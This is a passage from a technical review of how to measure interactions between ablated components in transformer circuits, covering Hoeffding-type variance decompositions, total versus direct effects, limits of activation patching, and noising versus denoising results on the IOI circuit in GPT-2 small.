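| Fixed baseline of zero | xy | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Marginal draw, one donor for both | xy + ρ | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Generalized Wick product | xy − ρ | 1.5 | 0 |
| Conditional draw | xy − ρx² − ρy² + ρ | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | xy − ρ − ρ(x² + y² − 2)/(1 + ρ²) | 0.3 | 0 |

With a baseline of zero, ablating either component makes the output zero, so the four-run contrast equals the intact output, xy. Taking the replacement activations from separate donors gives the same contrast on average, because both activations have a mean of zero. When both replacements come from one donor, the output under joint ablation averages ρ instead of zero, and the contrast becomes xy + ρ. Subtracting twice the generalized covariance, 2ρ, from this contrast gives the Wick product, xy − ρ.

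For the conditional draw, y averages ρx on prompts with a given x. Keeping only x therefore gives an average output of ρx², keeping only y gives ρy², and replacing both gives ρ. Combining these averages with the intact output produces the fourth row.

The definition in the last row requires an interaction that nobody could predict from x alone or from y alone. To find it, subtract the mean ρ and two main effects of the form a(x² − 1) and a(y² − 1) from xy. On prompts with a given x, xy − ρ averages ρ(x² − 1) and y² − 1 averages ρ²(x² − 1). The remainder therefore averages

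(ρ − a − aρ²)(x² − 1).

This is zero for every x only if a = ρ/(1 + ρ²), and the same value works for y. With the conditional draw, the interaction instead averages −ρ³(x² − 1) over prompts with a given x, so it still contains part of a main effect.

Under hierarchical orthogonality, the interaction's share of the variance is [(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)]². The share falls from 100% at ρ = 0 to 36% at ρ = 0.5 and 1.1% at ρ = 0.9, although the network computes the same product xy in every case. At ρ = 0.9, the two activations are so similar that xy is nearly x², so the main effects predict it almost perfectly. The Wick decomposition instead assigns all the variance to the interaction at every ρ.

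The Wick product is therefore better for testing whether the network combines two activations non-additively, while hierarchical orthogonality is better for testing whether an analyst needs an interaction term to predict the output on real prompts. A negligible interaction under hierarchical orthogonality is weak evidence that two components operate separately.

### Generalized functional ANOVA

Hierarchical orthogonality requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its variables. For example, the interaction between x and y can't correlate with any function of x alone or y alone, but the main effects of x and y may correlate with each other. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the idea to Stone's version of ANOVA for dependent variables, which Hooker recast as the optimisation problem of finding the terms whose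 sum fits f most closely in mean squared error, subject to the orthogonality constraints.

Such a decomposition may not be unique. If y always equals x, then xy = x², and one could assign x² to x, assign it to y, or split it between them in any proportion. Researchers have proposed several conditions that exclude such cases.

Stone assumed that the joint density of the variables stays between two positive bounds. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, relaxed this assumption. They require only that, for every split of the variables into two groups, the joint density is at least a fixed positive fraction of the product of the two groups' marginal densities. A correlated normal pair fails even this condition. If the correlation is positive, for example, the ratio of the joint density to the product of the marginals at (t,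 −t) falls to zero as t grows.

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decomposition exists and is unique under two other conditions. Non-perfect functional dependence implies that no group of variables is a function of another group, unless one group contains the other. Non-degenerate stochastic dependence limits how strongly the groups can be related by requiring a matrix built from their maximal partial correlations to be positive definite. For two variables, this means the correlation between any function of x and any function of y must stay below a fixed limit less than 1. A normal pair satisfies both conditions whenever ρ is strictly between −1 and 1, so the decomposition of xy above is the only one.

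Il Idrissi and colleagues also prove that the usual formula, which subtracts lower-order terms from conditional averages, gives this decomposition for every function only if the variables are independent. That explains why the conditional draw left part of a main effect in the interaction. The definitions are easy to confuse. For the output x + y + xy, Chastaing and colleagues give the interaction as xy minus its mean, which for their correlated inputs is the Wick product and violates their own orthogonality constraint.

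Because main effects can be correlated, their variances no longer add up to the total. Il Idrissi and colleagues divide each term's contribution into a structural part, which is its own variance, and a correlative part, which is the sum of its covariances with other terms. Chastaing and colleagues define indices that add these two parts and sum to 1. For xy at ρ = 0.5, each main effect contributes 0.32 (structural) + 0.08 (correlative) and the interaction contributes 0.45, for a total variance of 1.25. For the opposing heads with output 2x − y, the shares of variance are 157% and −57%. The negative share means the second head offsets variation from the first, not that its effect is small.

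Il Idrissi and colleagues offer another measure, the pure interaction effect. It comes from an ordinary ANOVA in which each variable keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. For the product of standard normal activations, it assigns all the variance to the interaction regardless of ρ. But computing it requires running the network on activations drawn independently of each other, so the extrapolation problem returns.

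### An explicit basis

Chastaing and colleagues computed the terms for a pair of variables by repeatedly estimating conditional averages. In *L2-Boosting on Generalized Hoeffding Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Champion, Chastaing and colleagues (2013) instead built functions from data by starting with products of one-variable functions and subtracting the parts that lower-order functions could predict. The number of functions grows quickly with the number of variables, so they used a greedy algorithm to select the useful ones.

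Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit formula for variables whose joint density on a bounded box stays between two positive bounds. Rescale each variable to run from −1 to 1. For a set S, each basis function is, up to a constant,

(product of one polynomial for each variable in S) / (joint density of the variables in S).

The polynomials are Legendre polynomials of degree 1 or higher, each of which integrates to zero between −1 and 1. The basis functions for S are hierarchically orthogonal, meaning that the product of any one of them with any function of a smaller subset of S averages to zero over the data. The average weights this product by the joint density, which cancels the denominator and leaves an ordinary integral over the box. The smaller subset omits at least one variable in S, so that variable appears only in its own polynomial, and integrating over it gives zero.

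Estimating the decomposition then becomes a regression problem. Ferrere and colleagues tested a simple version on six tabular datasets with 8 to 81 features. Main effects and pairwise interactions accounted for more than 80% of the variance in the predictions of the neural networks and other models they decomposed. They had to estimate the densities as well as the coefficients, and they don't provide error bounds for the result.

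The regression could become large for a circuit. If an analyst summarises each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with one number and uses polynomials up to degree 5, the main effects and pairwise interactions need 8,256 coefficients, including the constant. Estimating them requires many prompts but no ablations, because the method uses only naturally occurring activations and outputs.

### Do transformer activations meet the conditions?

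A transformer's activations don't jointly meet these conditions. Each head computes its output from the residual stream, so if the analysis includes the original token vectors and every earlier output, the head's output is an exact function of those variables. The decomposition then isn't unique, because one can rewrite any function of the head's output as a function of the variables that determine it.

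Leaving out some components may not be enough. The attention weights from one token position sum to 1, so all but one of them determine the last. Li and Janson note that an analyst can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from other neurons in the same layer. On a finite set of prompts, a head whose output vector differs on every prompt also identifies the prompt, and so determines the output of every other head.

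Low-dimensional summaries are more promising. An analyst could measure each head's output along one direction, or sort it into a few levels, so that neither head's summary determines the other's. Strong correlations would still make estimation difficult. If x and y are jointly normal with correlation 0.99, the correlation between x² and y² is 0.98, so their main effects are hard to separate using data even though the decomposition is unique in theory.

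Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) apply the decomposition to summaries of this kind in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. They use a vision-language model to score how well an image matches concepts such as "beak", and decompose a classifier that uses these scores. Their uniqueness theorem assumes that the joint density of the scores is bounded above and away from zero on a box. Each score is a linear function of the normalised vector that represents the image (its embedding). If there are more concepts than embedding dimensions, some scores are exact combinations of others and the assumption fails. The assumption is more plausible for the small sets of concepts that the method selects.

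Analysts can avoid these conditions by using factors they control. In the month-counting study, Arora and colleagues ran every combination of three months, which made the months independent even though the resulting activations were not.

A unique decomposition of natural activations can miss an interaction that an intervention would reveal. Suppose two learned features are each on or off, and no prompt turns both on. A constant and two main effects always fit the three remaining combinations exactly, so the interaction is zero under hierarchical orthogonality. An experimenter who turned both features on might find a large interaction, but only in a state that no prompt produces.

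## When one ablated component feeds another

Two components' activations can be correlated because one takes its input from the other. Ablating the upstream component then changes what the downstream one computes, so setting one factor also changes another. This alone can make two ablations interact, even if every function in the network is linear.

### A linear chain

Suppose component A outputs a = 1, component B copies it (b = a), and the model's output is b. Zero-ablating A sets a to 0, B copies the 0, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Zero-ablating B alone, or both components, also gives an output of 0. The four-run contrast is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1.

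In this calculation, B recomputes its output after A is ablated. The analyst could instead clamp B, holding its output at the value stored from the intact run. With B clamped at 1, ablating A alone leaves the output at 1, and the contrast is 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0. This choice affects only the run that ablates A alone, because ablating B already fixes B's output, and A is upstream of B, so ablating B doesn't change A's output.

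The table also includes two other invented networks with a = 1. In one, B counteracts A. In the other, B does not depend on A, but the output is the product of A and B.

| Components ablated | Relay: b = a, output b | Counterweight: b = 1.5 − a, output a + b | Product: b = 1, output a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A only, B recomputes | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A only, B clamped | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
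| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast if B recomputes | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Contrast if B is clamped | 0 | 0 | +1 |

In the counterweight network, B follows the same straight line throughout and never switches on to replace A. The damage is 0 from ablating A, 0.5 from ablating B, and 1.5 from ablating both, a pattern that makes B look like a backup for A.

Two ablations can therefore interact even when the components' outputs do not interact nonlinearly. Suppose the analyst scales A's output by a fraction s and B's output by a fraction t. In the relay, A then passes on s and B passes on t × s. Each step is linear in its input, but the output is the product of the two settings.

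With recomputation, the relay and the product give identical results in all four ablation patterns, so no analysis of those four numbers can tell them apart. For both, ANOVA at p = 1/2 assigns a third of the variance to the interaction. The relay and the product do differ in the clamped run. Longer chains produce higher-order interactions in the same way. For a relay of three components, the dividends from the intact anchor are −1 for each component, +1 for each pair and −1 for the triple. The variance shares at p = 1/2 are the same for this relay as for three interchangeable heads, just as they were for the earlier backup and relay pairs.

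### Linear responses in trained models

Ahmad and colleagues found many approximately linear responses of this kind outside the IOI circuit. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the two answers. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement towards their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 downstream directions (mostly single neurons) contributed to the margin.

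Of these directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted to the responses at three steps predicted the responses at two intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of each direction's response range, and adding a quadratic term changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. The responses levelled off beyond the natural range of activations. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical, because the researchers tested only directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. But the experiment shows that compensation for an ablation can occur without a dormant mechanism.

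### Total effects and direct effects

The choice between recomputing and clamping corresponds to the distinction in causal inference between total and direct effects. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes any effect of the extra aspirin. Its controlled direct effect is the difference the drug makes when everyone takes a fixed dose of aspirin. Its natural direct effect is the difference it makes when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

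Letting B recompute after A is ablated gives the total effect of ablating A. Clamping B at its output from the intact model gives the natural direct effect on that prompt, which excludes only the effect that passes through B. Researchers can rarely measure a natural direct effect in people, but they can in a model because they can rerun the same prompt.

The two contrasts can then be written as

recomputed contrast = (direct effect of A with B ablated) − (total effect of A)

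clamped contrast = (direct effect of A with B ablated) − (direct effect of A with B at its intact output).

Pearl notes that in a linear system the direct effect is the same at every fixed value of the intermediate variable. The clamped contrast is therefore zero in a linear network, but the recomputed contrast still includes the effect that passes through B.

The analyst can separate these contributions further with one more run that leaves A intact but forces B to the output it would give if A were ablated. Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, as described in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, then splits the total effect of ablating A into four parts. The table shows these parts for the three invented networks.

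| Part of A's total effect | Relay | Counterweight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, with B ablated | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Reference interaction: change in A's direct effect when B moves from ablated to intact | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Mediated interaction: further change when B moves from its intact output to its recomputed one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect: B's response, with A itself intact | −1 | +1 | 0 |
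| Total | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The reference interaction is the clamped contrast with its sign reversed. By this measure, only the product network has an interaction. Ablating A seemed to do nothing in the counterweight network because a direct loss of 1 and an indirect gain of 1 cancel.

Similar offsets occur in large models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct and total effects of every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. They measured the direct effect by converting the layer's output straight into logits, and the total effect by ablating the layer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the leading token's logit, and late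 MLP layers that had been lowering that logit lowered it less. This compensation occurred in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

Recomputing is better for predicting what the model would do without A, while clamping is better for studying how the outputs of A and B combine. However, clamping can create the unnatural combinations of activations discussed earlier, because it pairs an ablated A with an output that B might never produce when A is ablated.

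Clamping also enlarges the experiment, because a downstream component has three levels (ablated, free to recompute and clamped) instead of two. Two components then need five distinct runs instead of four. Treating all 26 heads of the IOI circuit this way would raise the number of combinations from 67 million to as many as 2.5 trillion, so in practice an analyst would clamp downstream components only in selected pairs.

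### A head and the layers after it

In many transformers, the shortest chain joins an attention head to the MLP in its own layer, which receives the head's output through a normalisation step. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the exact gap between recomputing the MLP and freezing it. Let r be the residual stream before the MLP, η the part of it that the head ablation removes, and g the combined normalisation and MLP. If the analyst leaves the MLP intact, the gap is

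g(r − η) − g(r).

The gap is zero when the analyst ablates only the MLP, because η is then zero. It is also zero when the analyst ablates the head and the whole MLP together, because no MLP output remains to change. To a first approximation, the gap is linear in η, and if g's curvature is bounded, the error is at most a constant times the squared size of η. Smaller ablations therefore reduce the gap but don't remove its linear part.

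A follow-up paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), covers components in different layers. Its cross-layer term for two layers is exactly the four-run contrast with recomputation. This term equals the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to the strengths of the two ablations, averaged over all partial strengths. For the linear relay, that derivative is 1 everywhere, so the contrast is again +1.

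The identity is sound, but the measurements are limited. In five small transformers trained on an artificial task, the median cross-layer term was 0.59 logits. The median total interaction, which also includes the responses within each layer, was 0.30, because the two kinds of term often partly cancelled. Khemais also tested three pairs of a head and an MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the IOI task. The contrasts were 7%, 12% and 33% as large as the two single effects combined. Three pairs are too few to establish what is typical. Because the downstream component could recompute its output, we also can't tell from the contrasts whether the two outputs combine nonlinearly.

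### Which states the runs reach

In the relay, the four ablation patterns of a full factorial produce only three states of the network, written here as (a, b). The intact model is at (1, 1), and ablating B moves it to (1, 0). Ablating A moves it to (0, 0), and so does ablating both. No pattern reaches (0, 1), the state in which A is ablated and B keeps its intact output.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) builds a general theory on this observation. It summarises each component's output by one number and treats a candidate mechanism as a function that predicts the logit difference from those numbers. The reachable set contains every state that an experiment produces. Two candidates are indistinguishable if they agree at every reachable state, however much they differ elsewhere. The blind space is the set of all undetectable differences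 within a chosen class of functions. An analyst can compute the blind space from the recorded activations before looking at any logits.

Consider a connection from A to B that is affine, meaning a straight line b = ma + c, and let a₀ be A's intact output. Patching A with various values while B recomputes moves the state along that line. Patching B leaves A at a₀. Now add this term to any candidate mechanism:

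λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

The second bracket is zero whenever the analyst patches only A, and the first is zero whenever the analyst patches only B. No amount of single-component patching can reveal the term, whatever the size of λ. (Statisticians call such indistinguishable candidates aliased, a problem that also arises when an experimenter runs only a fraction of the ablation patterns.)

In the relay, the extra term is λ(a − 1)(b − a). Ablating both components doesn't reveal it either, because the term is zero at (0, 0), where b = a. In the clamped state (0, 1), the output is 1 without the extra term and 1 − λ with it.

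Clamping misses a different term, (a − a₀)(b − b₀), if the analyst varies each component only while holding the other at its intact output, b₀ or a₀. Kadu and colleagues prove that, on a sloping affine connection, each of the two one-at-a-time designs detects differences that the other misses. Varying both components independently over enough values resolves both terms.

Whether an interaction can hide depends on the function that connects A to B.

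| Connection from A to B | Lowest degree of an undetectable polynomial term |
|---|---|
| Affine | 2 |
| Normalisation | 5 |
| Softmax or gate | None at any degree |

A polynomial stays hidden only if it is zero all along the curve that the state follows when the analyst patches A. For a straight line, the simplest such polynomial has degree 1, and multiplying it by (a − a₀) gives a hidden term of degree 2, the degree of an ordinary product. For a normalisation, the simplest one has degree 4, so the hidden term has degree 5. For a softmax, which involves exponentials, only the zero polynomial vanishes all along the curve, so the change in B from patching A exposes, in principle, every polynomial interaction. These proofs assume a continuous range of replacement values. With a finite number of patches, some polynomial of high enough degree always goes undetected.

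Single-component patching misses a larger share of possible mechanisms as the number of components grows. A polynomial of degree 3 or less in two components has 10 coefficients to estimate, so the class of such polynomials has 10 dimensions. When the connections between components are affine, single-component patching supplies 7 independent constraints, which leaves 30% of the dimensions undetectable. With five components, the class has 56 dimensions and patching supplies 16 constraints, which leaves 71.4% undetectable. These percentages are shares of the possible mechanisms, so they don't measure how likely a trained network is to use an undetectable one. A joint grid with four values for each component would resolve the whole class, but with five components it needs 1,024 runs per prompt.

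### How visible the missing interaction is

Kadu and colleagues next examined activations from GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on up to five tasks. They excluded captures in which the logit difference barely varied and kept 185, each covering one pair of attention layers with one choice of prompt and donors. They summarised each layer's output by its direct push towards one of the two answers.

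No nonzero polynomial of degree 3 or less was exactly zero on all the single-component states in any capture. B's recomputed outputs scattered around the fitted line instead of lying on it, so the hidden term was small on those states but not zero. In 171 of the 185 captures, its mean square was more than ten times larger on joint states, where both layers were patched, than on single-component states. In 180 of the 185, this ratio exceeded the ratios for 95% of randomly chosen polynomial terms. The ratio for the simpler product (a − a₀)(b − b₀), which ignores the connection between the layers, was above ten in 144 captures.

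The researchers chose this analysis after inspecting the data. Many captures share prompts, and when the researchers grouped the captures by prompt, every capture in 28 of the 38 groups passed the tenfold mark. This result concerns how easily an experiment could detect the interaction if it existed, so it isn't evidence that the interaction exists in these models.

Two mistakes nearly made the comparison misleading. The first was that the single-component patches extrapolated beyond the donor's activation while the joint patches did not. With this mismatch, 105 captures seemed to contain some term that joint patching constrained less than single-component patching did, but matching the ranges reduced the count to 9. The second mistake was choosing how to summarise B's output on the same data used for scoring. In a comparison of recomputing with clamping, recomputing then appeared to miss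 something in 103 of 170 captures. With a summary fitted on a different seed, the count was 26 of 120, although the two sets of captures weren't the same.

The researchers had expected a circuit selected under one patching design to perform much worse when tested under the other, but this prediction also failed to meet their criterion. The two designs selected largely the same components. Single-component patching may therefore identify the right components without showing how their outputs combine.

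### Does a Name Mover's effect carry over?

Suppose that patching a Name Mover changes the logit difference by 0.5. A researcher who reuses this number to describe the whole circuit assumes that the effect would still be 0.5 after a change to an S-Inhibition head upstream. Kadu and colleagues test this assumption with what they call the transport contrast. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the S-Inhibition head outputs u and the Name Mover outputs v, and let u₀ and v₀ be their intact outputs. The contrast is

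T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, v₀) − Y(u₀, v) + Y(u₀, v₀).

T is the clamped four-run contrast. If it is zero, the Name Mover's effect is the same before and after the upstream change. Single-component patching measures only the last two terms. The first two each need an extra run with the Name Mover's output clamped, because if it recomputed after the upstream change, it would output neither v nor v₀.

The researchers paired four S-Inhibition heads with the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small and tested each pair on three prompts. Thirty-one of the 36 captures passed their screening, and each covered 256 combinations of replacement outputs. Across these captures, the median root mean square of T was 0.0071 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest |T| in each capture had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect, and no value exceeded about 0.30 logits.

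A statistical model could not have replaced the missing runs. A cubic polynomial fitted to the single-component data predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero. Under one common assumption about the noise, the same fit appeared to detect an interaction in 26 of the 31 captures and in none of the controls, which used early heads with no known role in the task. Under five other assumptions, it also appeared to detect interactions in 8 to 16 of the 28 control captures.

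They then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. The criteria required T's root mean square to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the Name Mover's swing, the full range of its effects across all replacement values. Both criteria were met in all eight templates. The 0.10-logit limit was lenient because it was more than ten times the earlier median. The relative limit was stricter, since the template medians were between 0.52% and 0.88%. But the swing was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so 1% of the swing would be about 6.5% of the typical effect.

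The replication's comparison with the control heads remained unresolved. The researchers counted a contrast as measurable only if it exceeded ten times the computation's numerical noise. All 281 S-Inhibition captures met this threshold, but only 111 of the 268 control captures did. The researchers therefore don't claim that the S-Inhibition heads interact with Name Movers more than the controls do. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. Since the registered plan required every criterion to pass, they still classify the overall result as exploratory.

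Forcing the Name Mover's output also leaves the circuit's main connection untested. S-Inhibition heads redirect the Name Movers' attention, but a forced output can't respond to this. T would therefore be near zero even if the Name Mover depended entirely on the S-Inhibition head, as B depends on A in the relay. The small values show that the rest of GPT-2 small combines the two outputs almost additively once both are fixed, which is compatible with the serial dependence that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured between IOI heads. If an ordinary joint ablation of one of these pairs produced a large contrast on the same replacement values, most of it would have to come from the Name Mover's response.

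### A reporting checklist

Kadu and colleagues recommend that researchers who report patching evidence take six steps:

1. State the class of candidate mechanisms and the method of summarising each component's output before using any logits to tune them. Record when each choice was made relative to inspecting the data.
2. Save the internal states as well as the logits, and check which interactions those states barely constrain.
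3. Match the ranges of replacement values before comparing designs, or repeat the comparison without extrapolated values. Fit any data-derived summary on separate prompts and donors.
4. Test a fitted model on contrasts held out from the fit before trusting its confidence intervals. Keep the rejection of a hypothesis separate from an estimate of the effect's size.
5. Run all four points before claiming that an effect carries over, and state the tested states, the unit of averaging and the margins. Measure numerical noise by repeating the runs in different batches, and report a comparison as unresolved if either group fails the noise criterion.
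6. Allow for unequal variances and for patches that share a donor, and treat heads, prompts or templates as the units of inference.

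## Noising and denoising as two rows of one table

The transport contrast requires a researcher to choose a pair of components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues (June 2026, revised November) instead measure how one component interacts with the rest of the model as a whole. This needs no new kind of run, because noising and denoising together already supply the four responses.

### Four runs for one component

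The two factors are the prompt that the rest of the model runs on and the prompt that the component's activation comes from. Each can be clean or corrupted. Y(clean, corrupted) is the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt and the component's activation comes from the corrupted one. The other three combinations are defined the same way.

| Input to the rest of the model | Component clean | Component corrupted | Difference along the row |
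|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Y(clean, clean) | Y(clean, corrupted) | Noising effect |
| Corrupted | Y(corrupted, clean) | Y(corrupted, corrupted) | Denoising effect |

Two of the table's four cells are ordinary, unpatched runs, one on each prompt. Noising adds the top right cell, and denoising adds the bottom left one. Each direction therefore measures a simple effect of the component at one level of the second factor. In both directions, downstream components recompute their outputs after the patch.

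Vaidvanathan and colleagues take their names for these quantities from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The cause here is the change of prompt, and the intermediate variable is the component's activation. The noising effect is the natural indirect effect,

NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted),

and the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect,

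PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted).

The mediated interaction is

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

The first and third terms of INT make up NIE, and the other two make up −PIE. So INT = NIE − PIE, or

NIE = PIE + INT.

NIE is the negative of the effect of ablating the component, so it is positive for a component that helps. INT is the interaction contrast between corrupting the component and corrupting everything else, computed from four runs.

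Suppose the invented heads A and B work in parallel and are the only parts of a model that respond to the prompt. For head A, the rest of the model is then head B. Noising A lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.8, so its NIE is 0.2. Denoising A raises it from 1.0 to 2.9, so its PIE is 1.9. The interaction is 0.2 − 1.9 = −1.7, the contrast computed for this pair at the start. The main effect in Yates's sense is the average of these two effects, which is 1.05 with the sign used here.

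The names can mislead readers who move between patching papers and epidemiology. Pearl defined the natural indirect effect by leaving the treatment at its reference value and changing only the intermediate variable. In his aspirin example, doctors withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken with it. If the corrupted prompt is the reference, this is the denoising effect, or PIE. De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, call the noising effect the total natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure one. They point out that there are two ways to divide a total effect into direct and indirect parts, which differ only in which part includes the mediated interaction. For head A, the total effect of the prompt is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, and the indirect part is 1.9 without the interaction and 0.2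 with it.

### Curvature and the distance between prompts

The size of INT depends on how much the network's activations differ between the two prompts and on how nonlinear the later layers are. Relative to the corrupted run, giving the component its clean activation moves the residual stream by a vector δ_M. Giving the rest of the model the clean input moves it by another vector, δ_B, which includes every change that reaches the stream without passing through the component. Because the component adds its output to the stream, doing both moves it by δ_M + δ_B, so the stream's values in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram.

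Let Ψ be the function that the later layers compute from this stream to the logit difference. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The proof compares two opposite edges. NIE adds up the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M along the edge where the rest of the model is clean, and PIE does the same along the edge where it is corrupted. The difference between them is the change in that slope from one edge to the other, which is a second derivative. The bound follows:

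|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram).

Halving both distances divides this bound by at least four but only roughly halves the component's own effect, so interactions tend to shrink faster than effects as the two prompts become more alike. An experiment in the June version fits the formula. When the researchers gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from clean to corrupted, INT grew about linearly with the distance.

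INT is zero if the component or the rest of the stream doesn't change between the prompts. It is also zero if Ψ is additive on the parallelogram, meaning that it equals a function of the movement along δ_M plus a function of the movement along δ_B. The second function then adds the same amount to both cells in a row, so it cancels from the component's effect. An additive Ψ can still be curved, as in Ψ = x² + y² when the component changes only x and the rest of the model changes only y. If Ψ = xy instead, the interaction is the product of the two changes.

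### How far the two rankings disagree

If INT were small everywhere, the choice of direction would hardly matter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking every attention head in a model by NIE and by PIE and computing the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for IOI and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32.

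The choice of corrupted prompt affects the correlation as much as the task does. In the June version, the correlation for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names with unrelated ones. Swapping the names preserves the pattern of repetition, so heads that only mark where the repeat occurs have almost the same output on the original and corrupted prompts.

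The June version attributed agreement between the rankings to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. Greater-Than fits that explanation poorly, because its corrupted prompt changes only the last two digits of the first year. The bound concerns distances between activations, and changing one token can make those distances large. A low rank correlation can also exaggerate the disagreement, because it counts every head equally. Most heads have little effect on any one task, so the order of many negligible effects can dominate the result.

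Compiled models behave differently from trained ones. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the network's mechanism. Of 129 Tracr programs, 99 had no interaction, so benchmarks that use these models to test circuit-finding methods are a poor guide to how the methods handle interactions. Being built from affine pieces does not rule out interactions, contrary to the argument in the June version, because a function can be affine on each of two pieces and still bend where they meet. A parallelogram that crosses the join can then have a nonzero INT.

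### What each direction finds in the IOI circuit

For the IOI heads, the disagreement is also large at the top of the ranking. The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, with all the names replaced in each corrupted prompt. Ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
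| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. Ranking heads by noising would place head 9.9 twelfth, even though it writes the right answer more strongly than any other head.

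Denoising has the opposite weakness. Noising ranks all nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them, head 5.5, that high. This is largely because the corrupted prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring a signal about which name occurs twice can only help the later heads choose among names that the metric ignores. But restoring a Name Mover's output writes "Mary" directly into the stream. PIE is "pure" in that it excludes the interaction, but that doesn't make it a better measure of importance.

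PIE varies a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

### Ablating several components

When an analyst ablates a set of components together, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the joint loss is

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(i) + Σ xINT(T),

where the first sum runs over the components in C and the second over all subsets T of C with at least two members. They call xINT the cross-interaction. It is minus the Möbius dividend measured from the intact model, so the theorem restates the dividend expansion with the signs reversed. Replacing each NIE by PIE + INT then splits the loss into pure effects, interactions of single components with the rest of the model, and interactions within the set.

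INT and xINT have opposite sign conventions. For the invented backup pair, the same four responses give INT = −1.7 for either head and xINT = +1.7 for the pair. A negative INT and a positive xINT can therefore both indicate redundancy.

The theorem also applies to whole groups if each group counts as one component. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit therefore lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. Counting drops as positive, the cross-interaction between the two groups is −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52. Adding the separate drops would have predicted 6.19 for ablating all the heads.

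This affects the usual test of a circuit's faithfulness, in which a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. The loss of 1.44 is correct for that test, but it doesn't show what the outside heads do by themselves. Each group also contains so many heads that one contrast isn't enough to identify which heads interact.

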